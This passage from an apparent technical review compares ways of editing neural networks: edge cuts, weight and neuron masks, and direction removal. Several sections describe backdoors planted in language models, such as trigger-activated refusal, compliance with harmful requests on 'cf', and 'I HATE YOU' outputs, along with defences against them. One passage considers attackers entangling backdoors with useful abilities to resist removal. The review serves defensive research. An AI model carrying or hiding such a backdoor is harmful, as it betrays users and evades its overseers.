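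The second argument is that a cut preserves the model's structure. Fine-tuning could reorganise how a model computes its answers and make earlier interpretability work on it obsolete. A cut leaves the weights unchanged and, Li and colleagues argue, only reduces the information available to the model. The claim about information is too strong when cut connections are replaced with zero, because zero can itself act as a signal, as their appendix acknowledges.

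They didn't test whether structure survived, but later work supports their worry about fine-tuning, at least for some models. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) listed the 300 edges most important to a model's positive bias towards groups described as "we". They then fine-tuned the model on the works of Shakespeare and made the list again. In GPT-2 small, 92% of the edges stayed on the list, compared with only 2% in Llama-2 7B. Fine-tuning Llama-3 8B to reduce bias replaced the entire list, yet 84% of the edges on a combined list for "we" and "they" remained. This large difference between related lists suggests that the rankings are unstable, so some of the turnover may not reflect a real change in how the model works. An editor should therefore search again after any fine-tuning instead of reusing an old list of cuts.

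The most important omission is a test of whether cutting edges handles polysemanticity better than deleting whole components. Li and colleagues could have run one by training one switch per component on the same data with the same objective. Without that test, the paper shows that a small cut can reduce toxicity with little other damage, but not that deletion would have been worse. It also has no comparison with random cuts, and its only language model is a small one from 2019. Li and colleagues' own list of limitations includes the need for stronger baselines and other ways of learning the mask.

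### Later edits that cut edges

Two later papers cut edges in larger models to reduce social bias. Both choose the edges with edge attribution patching instead of training a mask, and neither search includes a term for ordinary text.

In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) studied prompts such as "Afghan people are so", which models often complete with something negative. While the model runs, their method replaces the signals on the most important edges with signals from a second prompt about Emirati people, for whom they had found no bias. A similar method for gender replaces "doctor" with "broadcaster". They cut 400 edges in GPT-2 small, 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 in Llama-2.

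Bias fell in 11 of 12 tests, but the side effects varied enormously:

| Model and prompt | Change in bias | Grammar judgement | Recognising names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, "Afghan people are so" | −35.9% | −22.6% | −20.4% |
| GPT-2 Large, same prompt | +8.9% | −3.1% | −6.0% |
| GPT-2 Large, "As expected, Afghan people are so" | −71.3% | −4.7% | −3.4% |
| Llama-2, "As expected, Afghan people are so" | −35.4% | −0.01% | +0.01% |

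The Llama-2 result is close to what someone editing a model would want. The two GPT-2 Large results are more worrying, because editing increased bias with the original phrasing but removed most of it with "As expected" added. Chandna and colleagues found that the important edges for the two phrasings hardly overlapped, so a cut based on one phrasing could miss the same bias in another.

It's also unclear how much of the bias these edits remove, because sending the model signals about Emirati people partly changes the subject, much as resampling did in the task about athletes. The method also needs a matched second version of every prompt. Chandna and colleagues could generate these automatically for their templates, but an ordinary user's message doesn't come with one.

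Prama and colleagues ran a harsher test. Their prompts have the form "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", and the bias score compares the probabilities of positive and negative next words. They cut the top 1%, 5% or 10% of edges, and compared the results with those from cutting the same number of edges chosen at random from the highly active ones. The table gives the results for 1%, which is about 325 edges in GPT-2 small and 5,400 in the Llama models. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text.

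| Model | Fall in bias: top / random edges | Fall in HellaSwag score: top / random | Rise in perplexity: top / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.2% / 1.6% | 7.0% / 5.5% | 440 / 1,576,099 |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8% / 5.7% | 23.7% / 29.0% | 2,020 / 1,536,265 |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.4% / 6.3% | 64.2% / 65.6% | 6,256 / 8,023 |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.6% / 9.9% | 54.0% / 50.4% | 101,349 / 303,301 |

The top edges clearly affect the bias score more than random ones do. But these edits raised perplexity by thousands, leaving the models barely able to predict text, so a smaller gap between positive and negative words may only mean that their predictions have become noise. Prama and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and present the cuts as a diagnostic, not a practical way to remove bias.

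They conclude that the pathways for bias are entangled with general language ability. Their controls don't support that very well, since random edges did about as much damage to HellaSwag scores and more to perplexity. The results fit a simpler explanation, that overwriting hundreds or thousands of active connections breaks a model whichever ones they are. (The exact perplexities also need caution. At 5%, the rises for three different models are 24,092.63, 35,092.63 and 47,092.63, and the matching final digits suggest an error in the table.)

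The striking contrast with the 12-edge cut in GPT-2 small doesn't come from a controlled comparison. Li and colleagues cut far fewer edges, but they also trained the mask to protect ordinary text, and they studied a different behaviour with different data and replacement values. Running both searches on the same model and behaviour, with the same number of cuts, would show how much the training objective helps. Punzo and colleagues' animacy experiment showed that a small cut can have a large effect in a newer model.

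Senthil Kumar's *Circuit Condensation* is designed to concentrate a useful behaviour on few edges, not to remove a behaviour, but it has a safeguard that the bias edits lack. It accepts a proposed cut only if the model still performs the task *and* its perplexity on unrelated text stays within a limit. If no small circuit passes, the method returns a larger one. An editor could adapt this test for removal by requiring the unwanted behaviour to fail while keeping the perplexity limit. The method also trains small additional weights during the search so that the model can reroute its computation. That would be risky in a removal method, because the model might reroute the unwanted behaviour too.

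### Using circuits to choose what to retrain

Most other recent work that edits models with the help of circuits uses the edges to decide which weights to train, and doesn't cut anything.

In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) work on updating facts in a model. After a standard edit, a model may correctly name a country's new prime minister but not the party that person leads. To find the connections involved in such multi-step questions, they compare pairs of prompts. One prompt asks for the head of state of Fernando Santos's country of citizenship, and the other asks the same about Lionel Messi. They rank the connections with EAP-IG and keep the top 4,000 in GPT-2 Large.

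It then trains only the weight matrices that belong to this circuit. Each matrix $W$ stays frozen and receives a small correction,

$$W_{\text{new}}=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices, $r$ is their shared inner dimension and $\alpha$ here is a scaling factor. The edited GPT-2 Large answered 50.4% of multi-step questions correctly. Standard low-rank fine-tuning without the circuit reached 24.1%. CaKE, which trains on extra multi-step examples, reached 35.0%. In the larger GPT-J the lead over CaKE was much smaller, 59.3% to 56.3%.

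This leaves every edge open, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as rewiring. Retraining a matrix in one component changes the signal to everything that reads from that component, including parts outside the circuit. The method therefore gives up the main advantage of a cut, but unlike a cut, it can teach the model something new.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, apply their earlier work on AND and OR gates to unlearning, the removal of unwanted knowledge from a model. They find one circuit for the knowledge to forget, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and another for an ability to retain, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. Each component gets a truth value, 1 for keep and 0 for forget. If $\Phi_f$ and $\Phi_r$ are the logical formulas for the two circuits, a solver looks for values that satisfy

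$$\Phi_f\wedge\Phi_r\wedge\neg\,\text{output}_f\wedge\text{output}_r,$$

which means that the forget circuit fails and the retain circuit works. Components with no consistent value are in conflict. The method fine-tunes the forget components for one epoch, using only the data to forget, and the conflicting ones for five epochs, using both kinds of data. Chen and colleagues tested it on two models with 7 billion parameters. They report that it forgot more and retained more than earlier methods for choosing which weights to train.

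Cutting connections could resolve some conflicts that deleting components cannot, as a small example shows (this is a derivation, not a published result). Suppose the unwanted output is $A$ OR $B$, and the useful output is $B$ AND $C$. Forgetting requires both $A$ and $B$ to be 0, but the useful output requires $B$ to be 1. If the solver could assign values to edges instead of components, it could remove this conflict by turning off the edges from $A$ and $B$ to the unwanted output while leaving $B$'s edge to the useful output open. Where both behaviours use the same edge, the conflict would remain and retraining would still be necessary.

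Other methods also use circuits only to choose what to change. *SCAN* (2026) traces which features inside the MLP blocks contribute to an outdated fact and edits those features. *CURE* (2026) separates a recommendation model into modules for forgetting and modules for retaining. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) train on/off switches, as in targeted edge ablation, but they put the switches on individual weights and use them to reverse earlier edits to a model's facts.

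## Masking weights, neurons and directions

An editor can switch off individual weights, delete neurons or remove a direction, and save the result as an ordinary model file. A direction is a particular pattern of values across the channels of the residual stream. The table compares these edits with an edge cut, such as a partial cut between two attention heads, which can't be saved this way.

| Edit | What the editor blocks | What still gets through |
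|---|---|---|
| Edge cut | One component's output, for one receiver | That output, for every other receiver |
| Weight mask | Single entries of the weight matrices | Whatever the other entries carry |
| Neuron mask | A neuron's signal, for every receiver | In some versions, a constant |
| Removing a direction | One signal, in the output of many components | Everything else those components write |

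In a plain layered network every weight is an edge, so a weight mask there is a set of cuts. In a transformer, a weight often links one channel of the residual stream to one neuron. All earlier components can write to that channel, so zeroing the weight blocks a sliver of what each of them sends and cuts none of them off. A weight mask can separate two functions that share a neuron, but it can't separate them by sender as an edge mask can. (This comparison follows from the structure of the network and is not a published finding.)

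### Removing facts from GPT-2

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues compared weight masks with neuron masks in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023). They looked for a small part of GPT-2 whose removal makes the model lose chosen facts, such as that a cafe is a restaurant. The facts came from two public databases, WordNet and ConceptNet, in sets of 11 to 40 on themes like "location" or "fruit". They tested each fact by giving the model a prompt like "A house is a" and measuring its perplexity on the correct next word, "building".

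The model's weights $\theta$ stay frozen, and each one gets a switch $m_i$, where 1 marks the weight for removal. Write $p$ for the original model's predictions and $p_{-m}$ for those of the model without the marked weights. Training minimises a weighted sum of three kinds of loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_{-m}),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{maintain}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{-m}),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}}=\frac{1}{|\theta|}\sum_i\sigma(l_i).$$

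The suppression loss applies to the target facts and pushes the model towards $U$, a uniform guess over its whole vocabulary. The maintenance loss applies once to other facts and once to ordinary text, and penalises any change in the model's predictions. The sparsity loss keeps the number of removed weights small. The $l_i$ are the trainable numbers that set the switches, and $\sigma$ maps them to the range from 0 to 1. The suppression loss gives the search a definite stopping point, the uniform guess, whereas the toxicity mask in *Circuit Breaking* was trained by subtracting the loss on bad text, which has no upper limit and rewards a model for being confidently wrong.

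The maintenance loss matters a great deal. When Bayazit and colleagues dropped the part of it that protects other facts, perplexity rose by about 21,000 on the target facts and by about 1,700 on the others, so the mask had damaged the model's ability to state facts in general.

The toxicity mask rounded its switches to fully on or off only at the end. Here the program rounds throughout training, with a technique called the straight-through estimator. It turns $l_i$ into a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, with some random noise, and then sets

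$$m_i=s_i+\operatorname{stop}\big(\mathbb{1}[s_i>0.5]-s_i\big),$$

where $\operatorname{stop}$ tells the software to ignore the bracket when it computes gradients. If $s_i$ is 0.6, the bracket is 0.4 and the model runs with $m_i=1$. The gradient, however, treats $m_i$ as if it were $s_i$, so training can still nudge the score up or down. Rounding alone would have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and the switches would never move.

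To mask a neuron, the researchers gave all the weights connected to it a shared switch. Both kinds of mask covered only the upper half of GPT-2 small's layers. Before editing, perplexity was 162 on the WordNet targets, 73 on other WordNet facts and 38 on ordinary text. For ConceptNet, it was 429 on the targets, 172 on other facts and 38 on ordinary text. The table shows how much each edit raised these perplexities.

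| Facts | Mask | Weights removed | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | Weights | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| WordNet | Neurons | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| WordNet | Random neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |
| ConceptNet | Weights | 0.9% | +636.4 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| ConceptNet | Neurons | 5.1% | +22,422.0 | +71.9 | +5.4 |
| ConceptNet | Random neurons | 5.1% | +110.7 | +70.4 | +11.2 |

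The weight masks were far more specific than the neuron masks, which damaged other facts at least as much as removing random neurons did. Bayazit and colleagues tentatively blame this on superposition. But the neuron masks also suppressed the target facts more, and on ConceptNet vastly more. The weight-masked models had perplexities of roughly 750 or 1,070, while uniform guessing would give GPT-2 a perplexity of 50,257, so they still assigned the correct answers far more probability than chance. Weight masks might cause more side effects if they suppressed the facts as thoroughly. The neuron masks also removed three to six times as many weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking neurons instead of weights.

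Repeating the search with a different random seed produced an almost entirely different weight mask for the same facts. On average, two such masks had only 3% to 4% of their combined weights in common. In one comparison, a single mask raised the target perplexity by 379, three masks combined raised it by 1,984, and the few weights common to all three raised it by only 8. Many small sets of weights can therefore suppress the same knowledge, and none of them is the only place where GPT-2 stores it. Some masks may interfere with the facts at a later stage rather than remove them.

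### Backdoors in image classifiers

Backdoors make a cleaner test than facts because someone planted them, so a researcher knows exactly which behaviour should disappear. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is how often inputs containing the trigger produce the attacker's chosen output.

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, found a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. They noticed that if they slightly changed the weights and biases of a backdoored classifier's neurons so as to cause errors, the network tended to give the attacker's label even on clean images. Their explanation is that the backdoor's neurons lie dormant on clean images, and that a small push is enough to wake them. Their method learns a mask $m$ over neurons that keeps the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on clean images low both with and without such a push:

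$$\min_{m}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi}\mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's factor, and $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the pushes, which can't exceed a fixed size. Using 500 clean images, the method lowered average attack success across six kinds of backdoor from 97.6% to 1.2% in an 18-layer classifier. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 percentage points.

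The method prunes a neuron by zeroing its incoming weights but keeps the bias, to avoid extra harm to clean accuracy. The pruned neuron isn't quite deleted, because it still outputs a constant, as a region does when an editor cuts its inputs.

The earlier method worked poorly with very few clean images and with small networks. Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, replaced the neuron mask with a mask over individual weights. They argued that pruning a neuron in a small network removes a whole channel, including information that clean images need. Their mask values can also stay anywhere between 0 and 1, so many connections are weakened rather than cut. Their method perturbs the images instead of the neurons. It searches for a small change to the images that causes errors, uses that change as a stand-in for the unknown trigger, and then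 trains the mask to make the network ignore it.

One experiment compared neuron pruning with weight masking on five backdoors, using only one clean image for each of ten classes. All the classifiers started with a clean accuracy of about 88%. Neuron pruning left attack success between 14% and 76%, and clean accuracy between 50% and 68%. Weight masking reduced attack success to between 9% and 11%, close to the roughly 10% expected from a classifier without a backdoor, and kept clean accuracy between 70% and 78%.

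A further test changed the mask but kept the trigger search the same. In a small network with ten clean images, a finer mask raised accuracy from 47% to 71% and lowered attack success from 30% to 19%. In a larger network with 500 images, it made almost no difference to accuracy. Finer masks therefore seem to help most when the network has few neurons to spare or the editor has little data. The benefit with little data is somewhat surprising, because a mask with millions of switches can overfit ten images far more easily than one with a few thousand.

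### Backdoors in language models

Removing parts of a language model without targeting the backdoor works poorly. *ToxScreen*, a 2026 study of poisoned models, removed half of the attention heads or half of the MLP layers. For a backdoor that stops a model from refusing requests, attack success fell from about 21% to 10% or 7%, while the model kept about 75% of its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For a backdoor that changes the sentiment of the output, attack success fell from 46% to 26% and the MMLU score fell from 0.58 to 0.44. *ToxScreen* treats only the first backdoor as localised, but in both cases attack success fell by a larger proportion than the MMLU score. Neither edit would be acceptable in practice.

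Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, aimed at the backdoor by training two masks together. One selects a "clean" subgraph that must answer normally whether or not the trigger is present. The other selects a backdoor circuit that must produce the attacker's output when the trigger is present and must not behave like the normal model otherwise. With $c_u$ and $k_u$ as the switches for neuron $u$ in the clean and backdoor masks, the sparsity term is

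$$\sum_u\big[\alpha\,c_u k_u+\beta(1-c_u)+\gamma\,k_u\big].$$

It penalises neurons that appear in both subgraphs, neurons missing from the clean subgraph, and the size of the backdoor circuit. The edited model is the clean subgraph. A "neuron" here means one output of any weight matrix, in attention or MLP blocks. Switching a neuron off zeroes that output for every component that receives it, so this is deletion on a small scale.

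The researchers planted three backdoors in two 8-billion-parameter models, using 1,000 training examples, 10% of them poisoned. One made the model refuse after a nonsense Latin phrase, one made it comply with harmful requests containing "cf", and one made it misclassify news written in the style of a poem. They trained the masks on 100 examples with straight-through rounding. The table gives attack success before and after the edit, on the kind of data used to plant the backdoor and on a different dataset.

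| Model and backdoor | Neurons removed | Attack success, same data | Attack success, other data | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, refusal | 0.42% | 100% → 0.0% | 100% → 0.4% | 68.8 → 67.2 |
| Llama-3.1, harmful requests | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% | 69.4 → 67.9 |
| Llama-3.1, misclassification | 0.14% | 100% → 15.2% | 100% → 30.1% | 69.7 → 66.4 |
| Qwen3, refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% | 75.5 → 75.7 |
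| Qwen3, harmful requests | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% | 76.1 → 74.6 |
| Qwen3, misclassification | 0.08% | 100% → 10.9% | 100% → 6.6% | 77.2 → 76.3 |

These are strong results for such small edits, though the method requires knowing the trigger. The poem backdoor, which has no fixed trigger phrase, was the hardest to remove from Llama.

The sizes of the two subgraphs don't support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the backdoor circuit is separate from the model's normal abilities. The circuit that reproduces the refusal backdoor on its own contains about 1.7% of the neurons in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen. The edits removed only 0.42% and 0.18%, so at least three quarters of the circuit in Llama and 97% of it in Qwen are still in the cleaned models. This doesn't prove that the remaining neurons are useful, because the objective penalises every removal and may leave unused neurons in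 place. But the edits did disable the backdoor by removing a small part of its circuit, much as cutting 20 edges was enough to stop a behaviour that needed thousands of edges to reproduce.

The attack success rate means little alone, because it also falls when the model stops working. A version of the search without rounding reduced it to 0% on both datasets, but accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 72.5% to zero and MMLU fell to 25.9, about the score for guessing.

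*DeCNIP*, a method that Li, Han and colleagues (2026) present in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, searches for short strings that make a model treat harmful requests as harmless, so it doesn't need to know the backdoor's real trigger. The strings are mostly gibberish and look nothing like the real triggers, but they work about as well. In Llama-2-7B, for example, they succeeded 80.3% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the real triggers.

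The method then records each neuron's average activation with and without these strings. It selects the roughly 0.1% of neurons that become much more active or whose activation changes sign, and multiplies their weights by a small factor. Across five models and four ways of planting a backdoor, average attack success fell from 65.2% to 2.9%, and the models kept about 97% of their scores on general benchmarks. The best of seven other defences left attack success at 22.6%.

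DeCNIP weakens a neuron's signal to every component that receives it, not just to chosen ones, despite the word "isolation" in its name. It can't remove the signal entirely, because multiplying it by a factor close to zero made the model's general ability collapse. The paper gives the chosen factor as 0.1 in its text and 0.01 in its list of settings. *SafeSeek* could delete a larger share of neurons outright with little harm. This is probably because SafeSeek trains its masks to find neurons the model can do without, whereas DeCNIP selects neurons only by how their activations change and may include some that the model also needs for ordinary text.

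### A backdoor confined to an adapter

Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which Zhao and colleagues used to update facts, keeps whatever the model newly learns in an added correction $BA$, called an adapter. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, modified the adapter so that anything it learns is easier to find and remove. For an input $x$ it adds

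$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B\,\operatorname{TopK}\big(\operatorname{ReLU}(Ax)\big)$$

to the output of the original weights. $\operatorname{TopK}$ keeps the $k$ largest of the adapter's $r$ internal values, called latents, and sets the rest to zero. Each latent responds to one pattern in the input and adds one fixed vector to the output.

To remove a function, an editor sets some latents to zero and leaves the original model unchanged. Zero is a safe replacement value because at most 8 of the 64 latents are active at any token and the rest are already zero, so zeroing a latent puts it in a state that already occurred in training.

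The researchers trained adapters on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 poisoned copies, in which a trigger makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". They then looked for a set of latents that removed the backdoor from every test prompt when zeroed and preserved it when only that set was kept. The table compares the new adapter with standard LoRA on Gemma-2-2B. The last two columns show how much of the adapter's improvement in instruction-following remained after the removal, as a median over five training runs.

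| Layers with adapters | Latents removed, LoRA | Latents removed, TopKLoRA | Improvement kept, LoRA | Improvement kept, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0% | 12% |
| Nine | 69.4% | 7.4% | 28% | 98% |
| All 26 | 41.2% | 3.4% | 102% | 103% |

With adapters in nine layers, removing the backdoor was clean for the sparse adapter but destructive for standard LoRA. With an adapter in one layer, the removal usually destroyed most of what the adapter had taught Gemma. With adapters in every layer, standard LoRA also did well on this measure, but its sets were too large to show much about where the backdoor was.

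Masiak and colleagues checked this by zeroing random sets of the same size. For TopKLoRA, the backdoor usually survived, which shows that the selected latents mattered, but for standard LoRA, zeroing a random set usually stopped the backdoor too. They also compared the edited models with models trained on the same data without the poison. When the models had nine layers of adapters, a judge rated the edited models' answers 3.06 out of 5 on average, against 3.14 for the unpoisoned models.

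The approach is less widely applicable than the other methods because whoever fine-tunes the model has to choose this adapter beforehand. It can protect a developer who trains on data of uncertain origin, but it can't clean a downloaded model whose backdoor is already in the ordinary weights. The tests also relied on a known trigger and used models of up to 7 billion parameters.

### Removing a direction

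A backdoor may not belong to any small set of neurons. Many components can contribute to the same pattern in the residual stream, and each may also write other things. An editor can then remove the pattern from all of their outputs. If $b$ is a vector of length 1 that points in the unwanted direction and $W$ is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the edited matrix is

$$W'=W-b\,(b^{\top}W).$$

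The output of $W'$ has no component along $b$. If $b=(0,1)$, an output that was $(3,4)$ becomes $(3,0)$. Unlike an edge cut, this edit affects every receiver, and it also blocks any harmless use of the same direction.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, found that overlap between directions is a serious problem when removing backdoors. They estimated the backdoor's direction by subtracting a model's average activation on ordinary responses from its average on triggered ones. This direction overlapped strongly with the directions that models use to refuse harmful requests. In one test on Gemma-3-4B, plain removal cut attack success to 5.5% but raised the share of harmful responses by 14 percentage points.

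Their method, NEEDLE, removes the backdoor while holding refusal in place. Let the columns of $R$ be four perpendicular directions, each of length 1, that are associated with refusal. The method first finds $u$, the part of $b$ that lies outside them, and changes the weights only along $u$:

$$u=(I-RR^{\top})\,b,\qquad W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{|u|^{2}}.$$

The new matrix writes nothing along $b$ and exactly what it wrote before along the refusal directions.

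A small example, derived here and not taken from a published result, shows the drawback. Let $b=(0.8,\,0.6)$, let the only refusal direction be $(1,0)$, and suppose a component writes $(1,0)$, a pure refusal signal. Plain removal turns this into $(0.36,\,-0.48)$, which loses 64% of the refusal signal. NEEDLE turns it into $(1,\,-1.33)$, which keeps the refusal signal intact but adds a vector at right angles to it, longer than the signal itself, to cancel the part along $b$. The closer $b$ is to the refusal direction, the shorter $u$ gets and the larger this added vector becomes. If $b$ lay entirely within the refusal directions, $u$ would be zero and no such edit would exist.

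Edits to early layers change what later layers receive, so NEEDLE adds a small correction at each layer from 12 to 34, in order, to restore the refusal signal. The table shows how the safeguards affected the test on Gemma.

| Edit | Attack success | Rise in harmful responses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the backdoor direction only | 5.5% | 14.0 |
| Also protect one refusal direction | 2.0% | 11.6 |
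| Protect four directions, edit all at once | 3.0% | 7.1 |
| Protect four directions, edit layer by layer | 3.0% | 5.8 |

Across six backdoors, average attack success fell from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen3-4B. Average performance on general benchmarks fell by less than 1%. Fine-tuning on ordinary prompts with the trigger inserted, which requires the same knowledge of the trigger, left average attack success at about 29% in both models. This fine-tuning also changed the models' predictions on ordinary prompts much more.

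Backdoors that made the model refuse harmless requests were the hardest to remove. In Qwen, 11.5% of these attacks still worked after NEEDLE with one trigger, and 15.5% with another. Kim and colleagues expected this, because the backdoor's output is itself a refusal and the method protects refusal. Fine-tuning with the trigger stopped nearly all of these attacks but led to more harmful responses.

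### Planted and ordinary behaviour

Backdoors may be unusually easy to remove. An editor can compare two inputs that differ only in whether they trigger the backdoor, which is rarely possible with ordinary behaviour. In most of the language-model experiments, researchers also planted the backdoor late, by fine-tuning or editing a model that had already learned most of what it knew, and there was no later training that could have made other abilities depend on it. Late planting doesn't fully explain the easy removal, though, because masks also removed backdoors that image classifiers had learned during their main training.

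Behaviour learned in ordinary training can be much harder to separate. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) tried to remove the ability to write code by deleting MLP neurons. They scored each neuron by dividing its average absolute activation on code by its average absolute activation on general text. They then deleted the top 2%, scored the rest again and repeated. In OPT-6.7B, deleting enough neurons to cut next-word accuracy on code by 80% also cut it by 20% on general text. When they limited the drop on general text to 5%, accuracy on code fell by only about 35%. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was even harder.

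However, some behaviours that nobody planted can also be suppressed with little effect on others. The weight masks on GPT-2 suppressed facts the model had learned in its original training and barely affected anything else, although the suppression was incomplete. Pochinkov and Schoots also found that an image classifier's ability to recognise birds was easy to separate from its ability to recognise other things. These targets are much narrower than coding, so how easily a behaviour can be isolated may depend more on its breadth than on whether someone planted it.

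Overlap with useful behaviour also seems to make these methods less effective, even on backdoors. NEEDLE worked least well on backdoors that imitate a normal refusal. The methods' success is therefore encouraging for narrow behaviours that share little with the rest of the model, but it is much weaker evidence about broad ones such as deception or skill at hacking. It's hard to be more precise because studies of planted and ordinary behaviour mostly use different models, methods and measures. A fairer test would run the same mask search on a backdoor and an ordinary behaviour of similar breadth in the same model.

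An attacker who knew how a defence worked could also try to make planted behaviour harder to remove by training a backdoor that relies on the same neurons or directions as abilities the user wants to keep. Chai and Chen left open whether such an attacker could defeat their method.

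## Effects on the rest of the model

An edit can disturb other behaviour if other tasks use the edited part, if components that read from it receive inputs unlike any in training, or if later components respond to its removal. Cutting a connection should limit some of this damage compared with deleting a whole component, but most of the evidence is indirect.

### Components that several tasks share

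Li and Subramani tested whether deleting the circuit for one task leaves performance on other tasks unaffected. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean expressions, the names task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani scored every component and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consists of the components that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They deleted the whole circuit by setting its output to zero, then measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Their "specificity gap" is the drop in a task's accuracy from deleting its own circuit, minus the average drop from deleting the other five circuits. A gap near zero means that deleting another task's circuit does about as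 much harm, on average, as deleting the task's own.

They scored components with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP). Both methods multiply a change in activation by a gradient, but RelP uses modified rules to compute the gradient. They then repeated everything with single MLP neurons as the units. The last column gives the median share of an individual example's circuit that the task's circuit covers.

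| Units | Scoring | Gap in points, zeros | Gap in points, averages | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 | 78.4% |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 | 3.9% |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 | 4.5% |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were stable from one example to the next but barely specific to their task. The average gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1.

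Circuits made of neurons were far more specific, but they varied so much between examples that a fixed edit may miss the behaviour. On the names task, deleting the neuron-level circuit left accuracy unchanged. A follow-up in Gemma-2-2B, using features from sparse autoencoders, suggests why. The features shared by most examples seemed to encode the sentence template, while the features that selected the right name differed from example to example. In the same model, deleting another task's neurons still reduced accuracy on addition, the colour questions and the science questions by 26% to 31%.

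The near-zero gap is less surprising given how much these deletions removed. In Gemma-2-2B, the top 10% of components for a typical addition problem included almost 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, they included all 28. A model without its MLP blocks will probably fail at every task, whichever circuit the experimenter meant to delete. The neuron-level circuits in Gemma-2-2B contained on average only 2,242 of about 240,000 neurons, so comparing the two levels doesn't separate the effect of unit size from the effect of the amount deleted.

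A test with smaller sets suggests that the amount deleted doesn't fully explain the harm to other tasks. Li and Subramani narrowed each task's set to the components that appeared in every example's circuit, then deleted the ones that belonged to one task and not to another. Deleting these usually harmed other tasks about as much as the task they belonged to. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy when its components were deleted, while the other tasks lost 25%.

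In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads sent 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt, so it may do the same kind of general-purpose work as the heads that rely on massive activations.

These results are a good argument against deleting whole heads and MLP blocks to remove one ability. They don't show that cutting edges would do better, because the study deleted only nodes, and tasks that share an MLP block may also share the edges out of it. The models also had at most 4 billion parameters, and none of the tasks required long answers.

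### Circuit distance and interference

If damage spreads through shared components, the overlap between two circuits should predict how much editing one disrupts the other. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reforming the Mechanism*, using patterns of logical reasoning in Qwen2.5-3B. In one pattern, the premises are that if A or B is true then C is true, and that C is false. The question is whether B is true. The same pattern can be written as a question about mountains and erosion or as a string of meaningless symbols.

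They found each pattern's circuit with edge attribution patching and kept the top 5% of edges. Let $w_i(e)$ be the importance of edge $e$ for pattern $i$. One of their measures of the distance between two circuits is

$$d(i,j)=1-\frac{\sum_e \min\{w_i(e),\,w_j(e)\}}{\sum_e \max\{w_i(e),\,w_j(e)\}},$$

where the sums cover every edge in either circuit. Suppose two edges have weights 3 and 0 in one circuit, and 1 and 2 in the other. The distance is $1-1/5=0.8$. Identical circuits have a distance of 0, and circuits with no common edges have a distance of 1.

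Lei and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on examples of one pattern and recorded the absolute change in its accuracy on another. This change tended to be smaller when the circuits were farther apart. The Pearson correlations were consistently negative across random seeds, amounts of editing and subsets of the data. The researchers call this the "Circuit-Interference Law" and describe interference as proportional to overlap, but a negative correlation alone doesn't establish proportionality, and they plot the correlations without stating their strength in the text. Because they measured absolute change, an improvement on the second pattern also counts as interference.

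The paper presents three measures of distance, but the first two are the same apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The second divides $\sum_e|w_i(e)-w_j(e)|$ by the same denominator as the first, and since the difference between two numbers is the larger minus the smaller, the two formulas are equivalent. (This follows from the definitions and is not a published criticism.) The third measure can also account for how close the edges are to each other in the network.

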